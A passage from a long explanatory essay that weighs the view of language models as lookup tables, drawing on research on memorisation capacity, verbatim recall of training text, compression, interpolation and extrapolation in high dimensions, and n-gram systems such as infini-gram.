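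| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 100 exposures to each fact | 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | Heavy regularisation | 0.785 |

The experiments differ partly in what they count. Morris and colleagues count every token of every string. Song and Ye count only one label for each string, about 7 bits, and leave out the information the model needs to tell the strings apart. Song and Ye also used tiny models, with roughly 5,600 to 20,700 parameters, and regularised them strongly by pulling all the parameters towards zero and switching off random parts of the network during training. Both techniques make it harder to store arbitrary details. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes to the gap.

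Repetition has a clearer effect. When Allen-Zhu and Li cut the number of exposures from 1,000 to 100 and changed nothing else, the amount stored halved. They also mixed the biographies with seven times as much useless text. With 100 exposures to each fact, this cut the useful knowledge stored by a factor of 20, although a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

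Web text contains a lot of junk, and most facts in it appear rarely, so a real model probably stores much less of it than these ceilings allow.

A mathematical result gives a far lower limit for a stricter task. Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Next-token prediction capacity*, ask for how many different contexts a transformer can match a given set of next-token probabilities exactly, when the probabilities follow no pattern. For a model with k parameters and a vocabulary of ω tokens, they prove that the number is at most

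k / (ω − 1)

The limit is roughly twice as high if the probabilities come from counts in a body of text. A single-layer transformer can provably reach the limit, up to a constant factor. The formula contains ω − 1 because each context needs a separate probability for every token except the last, whose probability follows from the others because all of them add up to one.

For a model with 8 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000, the formula allows about 160,000 contexts, while a modern training set contains trillions. The model therefore cannot be an exact table of arbitrary probabilities for its training contexts. To recite a text, however, it only has to give each correct token a higher probability than the others. One of the models Morris and colleagues trained had 667,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 2,048, for which the formula gives 326 contexts. That model stored about 2.3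 million bits of random strings, equivalent to more than 200,000 tokens.

### Applying the figures to large models

Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. If their figure of 3.6 bits per parameter holds at that size, the model's capacity is

8 × 10^9 × 3.6 bits ≈ 2.9 × 10^10 bits ≈ 3.6 gigabytes

The information in the training text depends on how predictable the text is. Assume that each token carries 2 bits once a good predictor has used the context. This is a low figure, which favours storage. Shannon's estimate of one bit per character would give about 4, because an English token averages around four characters. At 2 bits, the training text carries

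15 × 10^12 × 2 bits = 3 × 10^13 bits = 3.75 terabytes

The text therefore carries about 1,000 times as much information as the model can hold, or nearly 1,900 times as much using Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter. This gap is far larger than any dispute over the number of bits per parameter, so the model cannot have stored most of its training text.

The model could still have stored a useful selection of its training text. At 2 bits per token, 3.6 gigabytes can hold about 14 billion tokens, or roughly 11 billion words, which is more than twice the length of the English Wikipedia. General patterns would also take up some of that space. But if most questions concern well-known material, a model could answer many of them from a stored thousandth of its training text.

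For the forum commenter's model of 65 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, the same method gives a capacity of 29 gigabytes against 250 gigabytes of text, so the model could hold at most about an eighth of its training text. With these figures, the argument that models are too small is much weaker than the commenter's original figures made it look.

For a very large model, the argument fails. With 10 trillion parameters, the capacity is

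10^13 × 3.6 bits = 3.6 × 10^13 bits = 4.5 terabytes

That is more than the 3.75 terabytes of information in 15 trillion tokens. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could still hold two thirds of that information. A larger model may be trained on more text, and it would see most passages too few times to reach these limits, but the parameter count alone no longer rules out storing much of the text.

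However, a model could not fit the text into 4.5 terabytes without also learning to predict language very well. The figure of 2 bits per token assumes a good predictor. Without prediction, a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes nearly 16 bits, and 15 trillion of them take about 29 terabytes.

Developers of the leading closed models do not publish their sizes, so outsiders don't know whether models of 10 trillion parameters are in use. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tries to estimate these sizes from how many obscure facts a model can recall. A model can't work out the year a little-known museum opened, so each correct answer suggests that the fact takes up some space in its parameters. Li put 1,400 such questions to models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and found that scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. He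 then used this relationship to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores.

The first version of the paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the code and found two serious problems. The code rounded negative scores up to zero, although the paper described them as unrounded, which raised the small models' scores and distorted the trend. They also judged 131 of the questions ambiguous or wrong. One asked which country Cape Simpson is in and expected the answer "Greenland", but there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence take the drop as evidence that the method is too sensitive to such choices, and do not offer the lower figure as the true size.

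Li has since revised the paper to remove doubtful questions, stop deducting points for wrong answers, and give ranges from about a third of the central estimate to about three times it. A model's training can also lead it to refuse questions it could have answered, which makes it look smaller. The 10 trillion in the calculation above is therefore a hypothetical size near the top of the published estimates.

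### Passages reproduced word for word

A model has limited capacity, and one that recites its training text has used some of that capacity to store it. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2 the beginnings of passages from its training data and recovered hundreds of memorised examples. The same group later found that larger models reproduce more text, and that giving a model more of a passage makes an exact continuation more likely.

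Models rarely reproduce a passage word for word when it has few duplicates in the training data, and the rate of reproduction rises faster than the number of copies. In one comparison that Xiong and colleagues cite, models trained on text with its duplicates left in produced ten times as much memorised text as models trained on the same text with duplicates removed.

In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, had memorised a few popular books almost completely, including the first Harry Potter novel. They also found that most models had not memorised most books. This pattern is consistent with the limits on capacity, which leave room for many famous books but not for everything on the web. A novel of 100,000 tokens, at 2 bits each, contains 25 kilobytes of information, less than a millionth of what 70 billion parameters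 could hold at 3.6 bits each.

Reciting a passage is imperfect evidence of memorisation, because a model can continue "cat cat cat" correctly without having stored it. When Morris and colleagues trained models on large sets of web text without duplicates, the models completed training passages hardly more often than unseen ones. General prediction was enough to explain nearly all the exact matches. Reciting page after page of a famous novel is stronger evidence, because nobody could predict that much of the text from a knowledge of English.

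A model can retain traces of a passage it does not recite, so counts of recited text can miss part of what it has memorised. In some experiments by Morris and colleagues, the model reproduced no passage word for word, but its errors still showed with high accuracy which passages had been in its training data.

### Why storing rare examples can help

In 2020 the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued that memorising rare examples can be necessary for high accuracy. Many kinds of data have a long tail, meaning many categories that each appear rarely. A collection of bird photographs might include thousands of sparrows and a single hoopoe. Nobody could tell from the training data alone whether the hoopoe picture is a labelling mistake or the only example of a real species. A model that memorises the picture has a chance of recognising later hoopoes, which it would otherwise get wrong.

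A single category with one example, such as the hoopoe, hardly matters, but many such categories can together make up a noticeable share of future cases. Feldman's argument is about classifiers, so it doesn't carry over directly to models that write text, but it suggests that some of a model's success on new inputs may depend on individual examples it has stored. Finding memorised examples in a model therefore doesn't show that it fails to generalise.

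Skills and obscure facts also seem to differ in how much space they need. According to an earlier study that Li discusses, the number of parameters needed to reach a given score on common benchmarks halves about every three and a half months. But among 100 open models of known date, Li found that newer ones recalled no more obscure facts than older ones of the same size. Benjamin and Lawrence analysed the first version's data in several ways and got this result each time.

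If each correct benchmark answer were a separate stored fact, benchmark scores should have followed the same pattern as recall of obscure facts. Developers may have found better ways to train general skills, which would explain the difference. But small models may also have seen more material that resembles the benchmarks, and a few thousand memorised answers would take up very little room.

A model of 8 billion parameters thus lacks the capacity to store all of a modern training set, though the very largest models may have enough. In either case, capacity does not determine what a model stores. The table of single-digit sums in Levesque's Book B has 100 entries, which take about 500 bits. Even a small language model has room for both that table and millions of memorised sums, so we cannot infer from its size which of them it uses to add.

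## Compression and smooth interpolation as defences of the account

The counting argument and the capacity measurements are evidence against a table that keeps its entries separate, but a defender of the lookup-table account can drop that requirement. A zipped folder of letters still contains the letters, although no part of the file looks like any of them. The defender can then argue that a model similarly compresses its table by merging entries with similar answers into one record, and interpolates by blending the records nearest to a new prompt. Such a table could fit inside a real model and respond to prompts nobody had typed before, yet everything in its answers would come from stored text.

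### Prediction as compression

A good predictor of text is also a good compressor of it, because an encoder needs only −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gave the probability p. A method called arithmetic coding comes very close to this length. The encoder takes the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual first token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and carries on to the end of the text. The final interval is as wide as the product of all the probabilities, and the encoder writes down a binary number that falls inside it. The number of bits this takes is about

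−log₂(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) = −log₂ p₁ − log₂ p₂ − … − log₂ pₙ

Three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 leave an interval 1/64 wide, and specifying a number in that interval takes about six bits. A decoder with the same model can repeat the divisions, check which part contains the number each time, and recover the text exactly.

This sum is the error that training reduces, apart from the base of the logarithm. Training a language model therefore amounts to training a compressor, even if no one uses the model to compress anything.

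The conversion also works in reverse. The file-compression program gzip saves space by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier copies. If adding "e" to a text makes the compressed file 2 bits longer and adding "q" makes it 9 bits longer, gzip in effect gives "e" a probability of 2⁻² and "q" a probability of 2⁻⁹. Used this way, gzip is a small searchable store of the text it has just processed.

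In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) measured how well language models compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. Their models included Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and had been trained on text, and a transformer with 3.2 million parameters, which they trained on the first tenth of the Wikipedia data. The ordinary compression programs in the table worked on each dataset as a whole, while the language models had to work on pieces of 2,048 bytes. The figures give the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

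| Compressor | Wikipedia text | Image patches | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2, a stronger general program | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG, made for images | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC, made for audio | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small transformer | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla, counting its parameters | 14,008.3 | 14,048.0 | 14,021.0 |

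The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4 per cent on images and 16.4 per cent on speech, but the model beats the other compressors on either set.

The last row matters because nobody can unpack the data without the model. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) also points out that a strict count has to include the bits for the parameters. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, which is far too much for sending one gigabyte of text. It saves about 147 megabytes per gigabyte compared with LZMA2, so it would have to compress roughly 950 gigabytes of similar text to make up for its own size. Modern training sets are larger than that, so a large model can compress its training text even when its own size is counted.

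The small transformer is better evidence about what makes compression possible. It reduced the Wikipedia data to 17.7 per cent of its original size, even with its parameters counted, which beats LZMA2. Nine tenths of that data was not in its training data, so most of the saving must have come from general patterns in Wikipedia's language and markup. Those patterns did not help with the images and the speech, which the network more than doubled in size.

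Chinchilla compressed both images and audio, although it had trained on text. A store of human prose has no useful entry for a row of grey pixels. Delétang and colleagues allow that some websites may have encoded images or sounds as text, but think this unlikely to explain the result. They attribute it to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the context without any change to the parameters. Compression generally improved as the model read further into each piece. Chinchilla's result on Wikipedia is harder to interpret, because its training data included Wikipedia and it may have memorised some of the passages.

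### The blurry JPEG

In these experiments the decoder has both the model and a code for each text, and the code supplies whatever the model did not predict. A chatbot has only the model, so where its parameters do not determine a detail, it produces a likely one.

In February 2023 the science fiction writer Ted Chiang drew on this idea in the New Yorker when he likened ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. JPEG compression is lossy, meaning that it saves space by discarding fine detail from an image, whereas gzip's is lossless. As Willison (2023) summarises the comparison, ChatGPT compresses a vast amount of information and fills the gaps with grammatically correct interpolation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports that Chiang thought compression explained why the output looks new, without crediting the model with any real ability to reason. He wrote that nobody could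 find an exact quotation in such a model, "because the words aren't what's being stored".

That last claim is too strong, since models can reproduce long stretches of famous books. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) therefore amends the comparison so that some parts of the picture are much less blurry than others.

The blog post Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) makes a deeper objection. A JPEG tries to recreate one particular picture, but there are many good ways to write an encyclopedia article on a given topic. The post suggests that a model removes the randomness from human writing, much as a factory removes the water from orange juice to make concentrate, and adds new randomness when it writes. In mathematical terms, let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces the article x, and let p be a program that describes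 a set of m possible articles, one of which is x. Then the best p satisfies

|p| + log₂ m ≈ K(x)

where |p| is the length of p. The term log₂ m is the number of bits needed to pick x out of the set. A system that has p but lacks those bits can still choose another member of the set, and the result is a new article rather than a poor copy of the old one.

A commenter replied that Chiang's comparison still holds if the "original picture" is the knowledge and grammar in the training text, rather than its exact words. How well the comparison works depends on the request, since many different poems about a neighbour's tortoise would be acceptable but only one telephone number is right. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) makes the related point that compressing a passage by rewriting it can lose all the original wording but keep nearly all its meaning and use.

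Chiang's comparison also assumes that a compressor only stores what it receives in a smaller form. *Representation in large language models* replies that compression may be how a model forms the representations that guide its later behaviour.

### Compressing a table of sums

Levesque's Book C lists the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers, so it has 10^20 entries. Splitting each number into two five-digit blocks reduces the table to 10^10 entries, and smaller blocks reduce it further. With five-digit blocks, a machine can use the table twice, first for the right-hand blocks and then for the left-hand ones, adding one to the second sum if the first has more than five digits.

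| Digits per block | Entries in the table | Lookups per sum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^20 | 1 |
| 5 | 10^10 | 2 |
| 2 | 10^4 | 5 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 |

The machine in the bottom row is using the column-by-column method of Levesque's Book B, which takes only a few lines to write down.

Shrinking the table has also changed what the machine can do. With ten-digit blocks and a single lookup, it can't add longer numbers. Once it works block by block, it can handle longer numbers by repeating the same step more times. A table for five-digit blocks will add two forty-digit numbers in eight lookups, even though the original table contained no forty-digit sums.

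A procedure for addition saves space only if there are enough sums to store. Given the two numbers, the answer to a ten-digit sum takes about 34 bits to store, so a 1,000-bit procedure becomes shorter than a list of answers after about thirty sums. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces this way of thinking about learning, known as minimum description length, to work by Jorma Rissanen in 1978. On this approach, the best explanation of some data minimises the combined length of the explanation and whatever it leaves unexplained. Ordinary training only approximates this, because it reduces prediction error without penalising the length of the model.

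Lossy compression can shrink the same table without producing a rule. If the machine rounds every ten-digit number to three significant figures before looking anything up, fewer than a million entries will cover all pairs. The true sum of 4,812,377,905 and 2,259,140,618 is 7,071,518,523, and the machine gives 7,070,000,000. Nobody would notice an error of about 0.02 per cent in the brightness of a pixel, but in arithmetic it makes the answer wrong. Replacing the zeros with plausible digits would make the answer look more convincing without making it more accurate.

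So compression alone does not support either side. Enough lossless compression turns a table of sums into a procedure for adding, but lossy compression can keep the approximate size of the answers while losing their exact digits.

### Filling gaps from neighbours

The simplest way to answer a new question from stored ones is nearest-neighbour prediction. To estimate the price of a house, a program finds the most similar houses that have been sold and averages their prices. It can also give closer examples more weight:

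estimate = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here the y's are the stored answers, and each weight w increases as the distance to its example decreases. If the weights grow without limit as the distance approaches zero, the program reproduces every stored answer exactly, including any mistakes.

Mistaken entries need not ruin predictions, given enough data. *Fitting Elephants* (Mitra, 2021) explains why using a weighted nearest-neighbour method. A mistaken entry dominates only the estimates very close to it, and elsewhere its neighbours outweigh it. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* applies this idea, known as benign overfitting, to language models. When someone alters a famous brainteaser so that the answer changes, models often give the familiar answer. The essay suggests that this may be a local distortion around the original puzzle, which does little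 harm to the model's answers elsewhere.

### Double descent

Neural networks do not store their training examples in a list and average them, so a defender of the account needs some reason to think that they behave as if they did. Research on double descent provides part of that reason.

Textbooks used to teach that a model with too few parameters misses the pattern in its data and one with too many fits the noise, so the error on new cases follows a U-shaped curve as the model grows. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) found that the curve often turns down again as the model grows further. In one experiment, they fitted a simple network with an adjustable number of features to 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The error on new digits fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the network had just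 enough features to fit every training image and was useless as a classifier. With more features, the error fell again, eventually below its earlier minimum.

Researchers call this point the interpolation threshold, since "interpolation" can also mean fitting all the training data exactly. At the threshold, a model can fit the data in very few ways, and the fitted function may swing wildly between data points. A larger model can fit the same data in many ways, and the training method Belkin and colleagues used picks the one with the smallest coefficients, which tends to be smooth. In a demonstration with ten data points, increasing the number of features from 40 to 4,000 cut their measure of the coefficients' size from about 695 to about 159, and the fitted curve looked much smoother.

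Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, dispute part of this explanation for methods simpler than deep networks. Belkin and colleagues had enlarged a single decision tree until it could grow no further, then averaged more and more trees. Curth and colleagues showed that each change on its own gives an ordinary error curve, and that they could move or remove the peak by switching from one to the other at a different point. They treat all these methods as smoothers, which predict with a weighted sum of the training answers. The number of parameters such a method effectively uses on new cases stops increasing once it fits the training data, even as the raw count rises.

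A smoother literally blends stored answers, and it can predict well even with a great many parameters. It is much less clear that this describes a language model. Belkin and colleagues estimate that to fit its training data exactly, a network needs about as many parameters as the number of training examples multiplied by the number of possible classes. ImageNet has about a million pictures and a thousand classes, so fitting it would take about a billion parameters. The same calculation for 15 trillion tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 gives 7.5 × 10^17, so language models are far below this threshold and do not fit their training data exactly.

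### The argument that networks only interpolate

A 2022 forum post, *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, used double descent to argue that language models, like other networks, work mainly by interpolation. According to the post, a network reduces its input to fewer dimensions and then draws short straight lines between known points, much as a nearest-neighbour method does. Because this works only locally, the network cannot learn a trend that holds everywhere. In the post's example, a network trained on points from y = x² will never learn the formula, no matter how many parameters or how much data it has.

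For example, suppose the training points are the squares of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Halfway between 2 and 3, a straight line between their squares gives 6.5, close to the true 6.25. At x = 10, the right answer is 100, but the nearest stored answer is 25, and extending the last straight segment gives 70.

However, the six points do not determine the formula for any other learner either. The function

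y = x² + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 5)

passes through all of them and gives 151,300 at x = 10. People choose x² because it is simpler and more familiar. So how well a learner extrapolates depends on which of the many fitting rules it prefers, and on whether that preference suits the problem.

The illustration also fits language models less well than it fits a network that maps one number to another. A language model reads digits as tokens, can recognise the word "squared", and can write out a multiplication in steps. Whether it gets the square of 4,817 right depends much more on whether it has learned to multiply than on the shape of the curve.

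The post makes an exception for grokking, in which a network goes from fitting its examples to getting unseen ones right. According to the post, this should be rare because many different functions fit any given dataset, and training has to find the right one by chance. Its main evidence comes from Jacob Springer and Garrett Kenyon, who trained networks on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules about their neighbours. A network just large enough to represent the rules exactly failed to learn them from more than a million examples, while networks with many spare parameters did better.

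*Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives reasons to expect networks to learn general rules more often than the post suggests. In one theory, a solution that works for many training examples improves with each of them, so networks tend to learn it before a solution that works for only one. Networks also seem biased towards simple functions before training starts, since randomly set parameters are exponentially more likely to produce a simple function than a complicated one. Neither bias guarantees that the simplest function is the right one.

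### Neighbours in many dimensions

Interpolation needs stored examples near the new case, and these become scarce as the number of dimensions grows. A grid with ten values per dimension has ten points in one dimension but 10^100 in 100 dimensions, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The vectors in a language model often have thousands of dimensions.

Assuming that the answers vary smoothly reduces the number without solving the problem. A theorem by Ronald DeVore and colleagues concerns functions of d variables that are smooth up to their n-th derivatives. To approximate every such function to within an error ε, a system needs at least about

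ε^(−d/n)

parameters, provided they vary continuously with the function. For 100 variables, two derivatives and an error of 0.1, this is about 10^50. Real networks succeed with far fewer, so the functions they learn must have much more structure than smoothness alone.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, go further and argue that networks hardly ever interpolate. They define interpolation using the convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains a set of points, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. A new point inside the hull counts as interpolation, and a point outside it as extrapolation.

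For N points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions, they cite a theorem that a new point will almost certainly fall outside the hull, as d becomes large, unless N is more than about

2^(d/2) / d

In 100 dimensions, this comes to about 10^13 points, and in 200 dimensions to about 6 × 10^27. The numbers are so large because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its surface, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also notes. In 100 dimensions, shrinking a ball's radius by 5 per cent leaves only 0.6 per cent of its volume.

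A defender might reply that networks interpolate between learned representations rather than raw pixels. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with an image network that represents each picture internally as 512 numbers, comparing about 100,000 new ImageNet pictures with a million training pictures. With 10 of the 512 numbers, chosen at random, 90 per cent of the new pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. The share fell to 26 per cent with 20 numbers and 1 per cent with 30. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise finds that image classification requires extrapolation even in a 64-dimensional feature space, and calls the extent of that extrapolation significant but limited.

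These results refute the claim that networks succeed because new cases fall inside the hull. They do not rule out blending between near neighbours, because a point outside the hull can still have near neighbours. If the training points lie on a circle, every new point on the circle falls outside the polygon they form, even when it has a stored neighbour very close on each side. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether new points fall inside the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will generalise.

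Extrapolation can still work in high dimensions. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that, for certain highly structured functions of infinitely many variables, stable extrapolation beyond the sampled range is possible, though the error falls somewhat more slowly. This depends on the function's structure, so it doesn't help a lookup table that relies on similar stored examples.

### When one word changes the answer

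Smooth interpolation relies on similar questions having similar answers. In text, whether they do depends on how similarity is measured. "Which of these mushrooms are safe to eat?" and "Which of these mushrooms are unsafe to eat?" differ by one word and need opposite answers. "Could I cook any of these without poisoning my guests?" shares few words with the first question but should get much the same answer. A nearest-neighbour program that measured similarity by shared words would match the first question with the second rather than the third.

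A model that gets all three right needs representations in which the first and third questions are close together and the second is far from both. Chollet describes this in *The limitations of deep learning*, a post on the blog of Keras, a software library for building neural networks. He compares the input data to a crumpled ball of paper, which each layer of the network partly uncrumples. Each layer's transformation must be smooth and continuous, which he regards as a serious constraint.

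In this comparison, most of the computation happens in the uncrumpling. Once a network has placed questions with the same answer side by side, almost any method can read off the answers. But placing them there may require working out what "unsafe" refers to, or whether two negatives cancel. In an extreme case, a network could add the numbers in each question and place the question at the point on a line that marks their total. Reading the answer off the line would then look like interpolation, even though the network had already done the addition.

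### Equal scores, different behaviour

Compression does not establish which kind of system training has produced, however low the model's error on ordinary text. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Position*. The error is an average over the text that actually occurs. A prompt that never occurs contributes nothing to that average, so the model can do anything with it without affecting the score.

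In one experiment, researchers trained a transformer on strings such as "ab", "aabb" and "aaabbb". These strings obey two rules: they contain equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a follows a b. The researchers then gave the model prompts that already broke the second rule, such as "abaa", and checked whether the completed strings still obeyed the first. Adding two b's to "abaa", for example, makes the numbers equal.

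The trained model kept the first rule in 43.7 per cent of cases, averaged over 20 training runs, compared with zero before training. Reizinger and colleagues also trained two models with extra examples, one to encourage the rule on unfamiliar prompts and one to discourage it. All three models reached the same minimal error on ordinary strings, but differed widely in how often they kept the rule on unfamiliar ones. The researchers attribute the 43.7 per cent to the inductive biases of the model and its training, meaning the tendencies that lead it to one solution when several fit equally well.

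Real training text is so varied that few prompts have a probability of exactly zero, but very rare ones cause almost the same problem. If a type of prompt makes up one in a billion, 20 bits of extra error on each of them raises a model's average error by 0.00000002 bits per prompt. Reizinger and colleagues prove a version of this for in-context learning. In a simplified setting where one model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, they construct another that fails at the task, even though its predictions can be made arbitrarily close to the first model's by the usual measure.

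So two models can compress ordinary text equally well even if only one of them follows a rule on unfamiliar input. The experiment used a tiny artificial language, so its figure of 43.7 per cent is not an estimate for chatbots, but the mathematical point holds for models of any size.

### When a compressed table stops being a table

One way to distinguish a compressed table from a rule is by how much more storage it needs to cover more cases of the same kind. A plain table's storage grows in proportion to the number of cases. Merging entries slows this growth, but the system is still a table of sorts as long as new cases keep requiring new entries. When the storage levels off, the system has become a rule for that kind of case. For example, extending addition from ten-digit to eleven-digit numbers makes the full table 100 times larger but adds nothing to the column-by-column procedure.

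By this criterion, two stored points and an instruction to draw a straight line through them amount to a rule for y = 3x, since they give the right answer for every x. Many skills would be mixtures of rules and tables. English past tenses need a rule for adding "-ed" and a list of irregular verbs, and only the list takes up more space as irregular verbs are added. A language model can therefore be a table for one task and follow a rule for another.

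Researchers can't measure S(N) directly in a trained model, but they can leave part of a task out of its training data and then test it on that part. The model's accuracy should fall as the questions get further from its training data if it relies on stored neighbours, but should hold up if it has a rule that covers the missing part, apart from the errors that become more likely in any long calculation.

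The compressed table avoids the counting argument but makes less definite predictions. The literal-table account predicts that a language model will fail on every string it has not stored, which is easy to check and plainly false. A compressed-table account with a fixed measure of distance, such as the number of shared words, can also be wrong. But if the measure can be anything the model has learned, and the compressed table can be a procedure, then no success by the model counts against the defence. Someone could explain a correct forty-digit sum by saying that it was close to familiar sums in the model's representation, and "lookup" would then cover whatever a model does.

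A defender could make the claim testable by predicting that a model trained only on sums of up to ten digits will get almost every forty-digit sum wrong, even with room to write out each column. The column-by-column procedure would give the correct answers.

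## Actual lookup tables tested as language models

To test whether lookup explains the success of language models, researchers can build a lookup system and measure how well it predicts text. They have built several. Some match exact strings of tokens, and others use a trained model's representations to find stored passages similar to the current text.

### Matching the longest stored passage

Where an ordinary n-gram model looks back a fixed number of tokens, a variable-length version uses as much of the end of the prompt as it can find in its store. Take the prompt "Every Sunday my aunt fed the ducks in the", and treat each word as one token. If the store does not contain the whole prompt, the system drops the first word and searches again, and it keeps dropping words until it finds a match. Suppose the first match is "fed the ducks in the", which occurs eight times, six times before "park"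 and twice before "village". The system then gives "park" a probability of 6/8 and "village" a probability of 2/8. In general,

P(next token) = count(matched words + next token) / count(matched words)

A model limited to the last two words would have only "in the" to go on, and thousands of different words can follow that.

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built a system of this kind that closely approximates the searchable store, using 5 trillion tokens of text. They kept the text itself, with an index that sorts every position alphabetically by what comes next, so that all the copies of a phrase are listed together. They chose this over listing every sequence with its count because even the five-token sequences in 1.4 trillion tokens of text would take up 28 terabytes. The text and index take 7 bytes per token, or about 35 terabytes for the whole store, which is 250 times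 the size of a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each.

To measure accuracy, the researchers used a smaller store of 360 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and other text. They first removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test documents. They counted a prediction as correct if the system gave the actual next token a probability above one half. The system correctly predicted 47 per cent of the tokens in human-written documents, compared with 29 per cent for a model that used only the last four tokens.

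Accuracy rose with the length of the match. It was above 75 per cent when at least 15 tokens matched, so it must have been below the 47 per cent average for shorter matches. The median match was six tokens. For more than half of the tokens in the test, the matched passage had only one continuation in the store, and that continuation was correct 75 per cent of the time. The system was therefore right on at most about a fifth of the remaining tokens, partly because a token is less likely to get a probability above one half when several different tokens have followed the same passage.

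The system was good at finishing long words such as "hippopotamus", stock phrases, and names such as "Trinity College". It was poor at recalling facts, such as which name should come next in a sentence. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor recall to a lack of context. Even if an earlier sentence in the example above had said that the ducks had moved to the canal, the count for "park" would stay the same.

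The table still contained information that large models lacked. Blending its predictions with those of Meta's Llama 2 70B cut the model's perplexity on the Pile's test documents from 4.65 to 3.95. Perplexity measures prediction error, and a perplexity of 4 means that a model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A table built from the Pile also cut GPT-J's perplexity from 6.51 to 5.85, even though GPT-J had trained on the same collection. The table would have added little if GPT-J had kept all of that text in a usable form.

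The blended system's better predictions did not lead to better writing. In preliminary experiments by Liu and colleagues, the system sometimes chose a completely irrelevant token, and the text then went off topic.

### How often n-gram rules agree with a transformer

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) examined how closely a transformer's predictions resemble a table's, which the table's accuracy on human text does not show. Nguyen trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and a 1.4-billion-parameter transformer on Wikipedia. He then tried to match each model's individual predictions with rules based on counts from that model's training text.

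Each of the several hundred rules uses up to seven of the most recent tokens and can keep a token, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed "the tired dog", another counts what followed "the dog", and a third counts what followed "the", then any word, then "dog". For every token in the test text, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's and checked whether both gave the same token the highest probability. The two agreed on 79 per cent of tokens in the stories and 68 per cent in Wikipedia.

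These figures overstate how well the rules predict the transformer's output, because Nguyen chose the best rule for each token after seeing the transformer's prediction. A single fixed rule, which always used the longest match of up to seven tokens, gave the same prediction as the transformer for only 56.7 per cent of tokens in the stories and 43.9 per cent in Wikipedia. Nguyen calls his result a description of the predictions and not an explanation, since it gives no way to tell in advance which rule will fit.

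A rule and the transformer can also agree on the top token but differ in the other probabilities. For the stories, an average of about 27 per cent of the total probability would have to move between tokens to turn the best rule's prediction into the transformer's. For Wikipedia, it was 39 per cent.

Still, the transformer trained on stories and the best rule sometimes agree even when both are wrong. The transformer predicted the actual next token 69.6 per cent of the time, so it must have made the same mistake as the best rule on at least 8 per cent of tokens. After "Roxy loved to", for instance, both predicted "play" when the story continued with "climb". During training, the transformer's predictions first moved towards those of rules that use a few tokens, then away from them and towards those of rules that use six or seven. Local word patterns are a large part of what such a model learns.

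But a model can agree with n-gram rules on most tokens and still produce its answers in a different way, because most tokens in an answer are routine. Suppose someone asks a model for 132 × 832 and it replies with 40 tokens, three of which make up the product, 109,824. Rules based on short runs of words could match the other 37 tokens, or 92.5 per cent of the reply, and still miss the three that determine whether the answer is right. As with addition, an n-gram rule whose context leaves out either number cannot determine the product.

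Disagreements on single tokens also add up over a longer text. If the transformer and the best rule agreed on 79 per cent of tokens, with each token independent of the others, they would agree on 20 tokens in a row less than 1 per cent of the time. Nguyen thinks current models go well beyond such rules, and gives the example of a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics. He speculates that a similar analysis might work with rules about categories of words, but nobody has yet written down a suitable set.

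### How much generated text is new

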